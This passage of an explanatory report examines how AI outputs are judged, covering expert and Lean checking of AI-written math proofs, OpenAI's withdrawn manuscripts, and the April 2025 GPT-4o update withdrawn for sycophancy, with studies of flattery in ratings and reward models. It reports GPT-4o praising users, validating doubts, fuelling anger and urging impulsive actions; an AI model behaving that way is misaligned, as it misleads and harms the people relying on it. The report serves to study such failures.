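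OpenAI shared attempts at all ten problems just after the deadline. According to The Sociable, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that, based on expert feedback, six of them (2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February the company had dropped problem 2 from that list. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) credits the change to the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, but does not name who found the error.

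Google DeepMind ran two versions of Aletheia, its AI agent for mathematical research, on all ten problems. Both produced proofs for the same six and returned no solution for the other four. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) published the verdicts they had sent to the organisers before the deadline and the ones they reached later. They counted a proof as correct if it was publishable after minor revisions. The table shows the main changes at both companies.

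| Attempt | First verdict | Later verdict | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, problem 2 | Likely correct | Incorrect | Organisers' comments and public analysis |
| Aletheia A, problem 8 | Correct (3 of 3 experts) | Inadequate | Closer reading |
| Aletheia B, problem 8 | Correct (3 of 3 experts) | Correct (5 of 7 experts) | More experts consulted |
| Aletheia B, problem 7 | Probably incorrect | Correct (3 of 3 experts) | First verdict was a cautious guess |
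| Aletheia A, problem 10 | Incorrect | Correct (2 of 2 experts) | An expert's view had been misreported |

Aletheia A's proof for problem 8 comes closest to the five-step test because the text and the standard stayed the same while experts did more work. All three experts had approved the proof after what Feng and colleagues call quick appraisals. On closer examination, one expert called it "sketchy in some important places" and said it had gaps that were arguably errors. Three approvals offer little protection against such gaps if all three experts skimmed the same steps.

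The experts disagreed about Aletheia B's proof of the same problem because they had different standards for how much detail a publishable proof needs, not because some had missed an error. Four were specialists in symplectic geometry, the field the problem comes from, and three worked in neighbouring fields. One from each group considered the proof incomplete. The weakest part was a step that smooths a surface at its corners and then has to extend the smoothing along the edges. According to Feng and colleagues, the experts essentially agreed about the mathematics, and none said the argument was wrong.

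DeepMind had sent the organisers nine verdicts on these two versions of Aletheia. Three later changed category, two of them from incorrect to correct, as the table shows. So first verdicts can be too harsh as well as too lenient. A study that re-examines only approved outputs, as the five-step test does, would have caught the mistaken verdict on problem 8 but would not have reopened problems 7 and 10.

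Both companies were judging their own systems, and some of DeepMind's experts were partly affiliated with Google. OpenAI's experts had also influenced some of the proofs they judged, because the company asked its model to expand or clarify parts of them after expert feedback. DeepMind did not let anyone alter Aletheia's proofs or ask it for clarification.

### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians can leave part of this judgment to a program. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes checking with Lean, a formal language for definitions, theorems and proofs.

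1. A person or an AI model writes the theorem in Lean, using precise definitions of every term.
2. A person or an AI model writes a proof in the same language.
3. Lean's kernel, a small program that users have to trust, checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved.
4. People read the formal theorem and decide whether it says what they meant.

Formal proof checking is the strongest tool-based second judgment in use. The kernel applies the same rules to every step, and confident wording doesn't affect the result. A formal version of the proof for problem 8 would need every detail of the smoothing step, because the kernel rejects any gap that the proof doesn't mark as unproved. If the check fails, the theorem may still be true, since the formal proof may only be incomplete.

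A successful check does not verify the fourth step. The program at the beginning of this report starts its maximum at zero. Suppose someone states in Lean that it returns the largest number in any non-empty list, but defines the lists as containing only natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). That statement is true and Lean will accept a correct proof of it, but the program still returns 0 for the list −4, −2.

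Experts make mistakes like this fairly often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra look for mistakes and checked what the models reported.

| Result of the AI audit | Theorems |
|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
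| Assumption missing from the published paper | 7 |
| Mistake in the Lean translation | 11 |

The 11 mistakes are 22% of the translations that people had already reviewed. The seven missing assumptions were mostly trivial, but the published theorems were false without them. This audit resembled the five-step test, except that people had written the work being checked. The researchers do not say how many false alarms they dismissed. A larger collection, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 formal statements by October 2026 and had received 511 corrections of this type.

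The same question arose over a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026 OpenAI released the proof, which covers a version of the equations with an outside force, along with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Readers can trust the kernel's result without reading all those lines, but they do need to read the theorem and the definitions it depends on. Liu reports that mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

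### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems posed to the model. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

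The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reported that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some and clarifying assumptions or correcting a citation in the rest. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits experts with finding the sign error.

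These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the error rate is unknown because nobody had checked all the rest. It also depends on how OpenAI selected the results, since even a careful reviewer can approve a set with a high proportion of errors when most of the attempts are wrong. Suppose a model solves 300 problems and writes wrong proofs for 3,000 others. If a reviewer passes every correct proof and only 2% of the wrong ones, the published set will contain 360 results, and 60 of them (17%) will be wrong. A Lean check would remove the faulty proofs, so the only errors left would be cases where the formal theorem differs from the intended one.

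Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. He expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about proofs that haven't been checked in Lean.

Expert review has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Bad writing makes the work harder. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Errors in such a proof can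 go unnoticed because people can't follow it, as with the tangled programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

AI critics have begun to fill part of the gap. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) introduces OSVerify, in which one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and a second judges whether each is real and how serious it is. OSVerify is designed to reject as many wrong proofs as possible (a high s) while rejecting very few correct ones (a cap on f). In a test on First Proof problems with a deliberately weak model and f capped at 5%, it rejected 58% of the wrong solutions, compared with 36% for a vote among 16 separate verdicts. The test included only 35 correct solutions, so the cap allowed one false rejection, and the true value of f could be well above 5%.

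OSVerify also reviewed 11 of OpenAI's preprints on prominent problems and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Liu, who worked on the system, says that OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes and that experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after revision, so an expert who had approved only those conclusions would have had no reason to change the verdict, while one who had approved the proofs as written would.

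## The GPT-4o update that users liked and expert testers doubted

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The testers could not check their impression by rereading a proof or running a program, and the approval they doubted came from the public, not from hired raters.

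### A new reward and a mixed review

On 29 April 2025, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a more detailed explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines them into one update. During reinforcement learning, it scores the model's replies with several weighted reward signals. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

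Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals that favour agreement give them 0.5 and 0.8. If those other signals have a share *w* of the total weight, then

frank reply = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering reply = 0.6 + 0.2*w*

The flattering reply scores higher than the frank one once *w* exceeds 0.4. If *w* starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.15, either change alone raises it only to 0.35, and the frank reply still scores higher. Both together raise it to 0.5, and training begins to favour flattery.

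Before launch, OpenAI ran the combined model on fixed sets of test questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which measures thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the model, though neither account gives figures.

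Experienced model designers also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI weighed these few subjective doubts against the update's good results and launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

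OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that people were noticing inappropriate praise by the weekend. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company found that, besides flattering users, the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

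### Why a good trial was weak evidence

If people enjoy flattery, sycophantic and good updates will both do well in an A/B test. A positive result therefore gave OpenAI little reason to dismiss the expert testers' suspicion that something was wrong with the model's manner.

The testers' doubts were better evidence than users' approval, but as with critiques, how much better depends on how often testers also object to sound work. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, but its accounts do not include what testers thought of the others, and one correct warning is not enough to show how reliable the testers are.

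The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on the New York Times, says that an internal team warned about sycophancy in a planned update and that management overrode the warning because it cared more about engagement. OpenAI says only that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the warning came from people outside that testing.

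### What the approval and the doubts can prove

Real users approved the update, which suggests that human misjudgment contributed to the problem, not only reward-model error. But their overall approval doesn't show that they liked the flattery. Suppose flattery appears in 20% of side-by-side comparisons, and the new model wins only 40% of those. If it wins 59% of the rest because its information is more up to date, it still wins about 55% overall.

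Errors in the reward model could also have contributed. A reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has to predict what users would think of new replies, and OpenAI doesn't describe how it did this. If the predictor had learned that people slightly prefer warm replies, it might have given its highest scores to gushing ones that most people would dislike. ISPR's *Perils of presence* reports that Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said the company had not "bak[ed] in enough nuance" in its use of such feedback. That could describe a poor predictor or an accurate one that was given too much weight.

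The testers also did not judge the same answers that users had liked. They gave an opinion of the model as a whole and named no flaw that anyone could check. A user may be right to give a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan, because the plan may be good. The fault becomes obvious only when the model praises every plan, and a tester who tries many conversations is more likely to notice that.

Ordinary users also complained after the launch, so expertise cannot explain the whole disagreement. Some may have enjoyed the compliments at first and tired of them later, which would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so complaints from a small minority could have been very visible even if most users were happy.

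The new thumbs reward may not be the only cause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the "last couple" of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", which suggests the problem began before this update. OpenAI also says memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

Finally, some people may want a flattering model, so their approval would reflect taste rather than a missed error. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 but soon brought it back, saying that some paying users preferred its conversational style and warmth, according to *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, so this shows that people liked GPT-4o's warmth in general, not that they wanted its most sycophantic version. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved* attributes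 both the model's popularity and its potential for harm to its tendency to form emotional bonds with people, often by mirroring and encouraging them.

### Records that would settle the cause

OpenAI could answer most of these questions with the following records, some of which it would have to create.

| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Pairs of replies from the A/B test, with users' choices | Did users prefer the flattering replies or like the update for other reasons? |
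| Each reward signal's score for those replies | Did the scores match users' choices, or was there reward-model error? |
| Models trained with each change alone, and with all changes but one | Which changes, or combinations of them, caused the flattery? |
| The testers' notes and conversations | Which replies seemed wrong, and do new raters agree? |
| The same users' ratings over several weeks | Did their approval fade? |

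To find out whether users approved flattering replies by mistake or because they preferred them, OpenAI would also have to show those users a frank reply and ask which of the two they would rather have had.

Investigators may obtain some of these records. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention.

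### Persuasive agreement with false beliefs

Controlled experiments can show whether people approve of flattering answers when nothing else about the model has changed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write two replies to each, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed. To make the agreeing replies as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

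Five crowd workers compared each pair and could not check facts. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic reply to the detailed correction 45% of the time for the hardest group of misconceptions. It preferred the sycophantic reply 95% of the time when the alternative was a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right", but that figure also reflects a preference for detail.

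The workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had no reason to feel flattered. When they chose the wrong reply, they probably found its argument convincing. Their choices are good evidence of human misjudgment, but they don't measure how much people enjoy being told they are right.

The results for the hardest group are less certain. Sharma and colleagues ranked misconceptions by the probability Claude 2 assigned to their being true, so any that really are true would tend to end up in this group. They concede that some of the misconceptions may be true. One claim in the group, that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, is at least arguable.

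### Flattering advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the raters were the people being flattered. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit post whose writer the community had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the writer's behaviour. In a third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns.

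The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of reply | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral style | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, "human" or "AI" adviser | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

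People rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return to the same adviser. A reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would reflect the higher rating but not the user's decision not to apologize.

Participants often called the flattering models "objective", "fair" or "honest". This suggests that many mistook agreement for impartial judgment rather than knowingly choosing flattery. But the experiments did not include neutral replies, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read them as approval. The higher ratings could reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for praise. Each participant also had only one exchange, so the results cannot show whether the appeal wears off.

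### How strongly ratings favour agreement

Ratings collected for training show a weaker pattern. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which people preferred the reply that agreed more, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

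| Collection | Raters | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and the preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Sharma and colleagues found in HH-RLHF data that raters favour replies matching a user's views, which may partly reflect cases where the reply was right to agree.

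Chatbot Arena is the most similar of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because people vote on replies to their own prompts. Its raters favoured agreement most strongly on moral claims that deserved correction. Training can amplify even a modest preference, as the covariance formula from Shapira and colleagues shows.

Models can also learn flattery without human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one whose judge's instructions played those values down. The researchers chose the values because they were likely to produce this effect, so the experiment shows that this can happen, not that it is common.

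### New release rules and a test for sycophancy

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' opinions, even when A/B results look good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. OpenAI also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models before release, and list known limitations when it announces updates.

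SycoDrift, a test that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built at Meta, measures sycophancy without asking whether users like the replies.

1. The model receives one of 3,298 messages written for fictional users. Each contains a claim whose validity the researchers have already labelled.
2. An AI grader places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.
3. The grader combines this with the label and flags the reply if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

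The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples. Meta's researchers used SycoDrift to study the causes of sycophancy, not to decide whether to release a model. A release test would also need plainly true claims as a control, because SycoDrift's labels cover only invalid, contested and unverifiable claims.

Developers also need to run such tests with memory on. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, so a model that passes with an empty history may still flatter a user it has information about.

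Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require such audits before release. They argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy on their own, because sycophancy encourages people to keep using their products.
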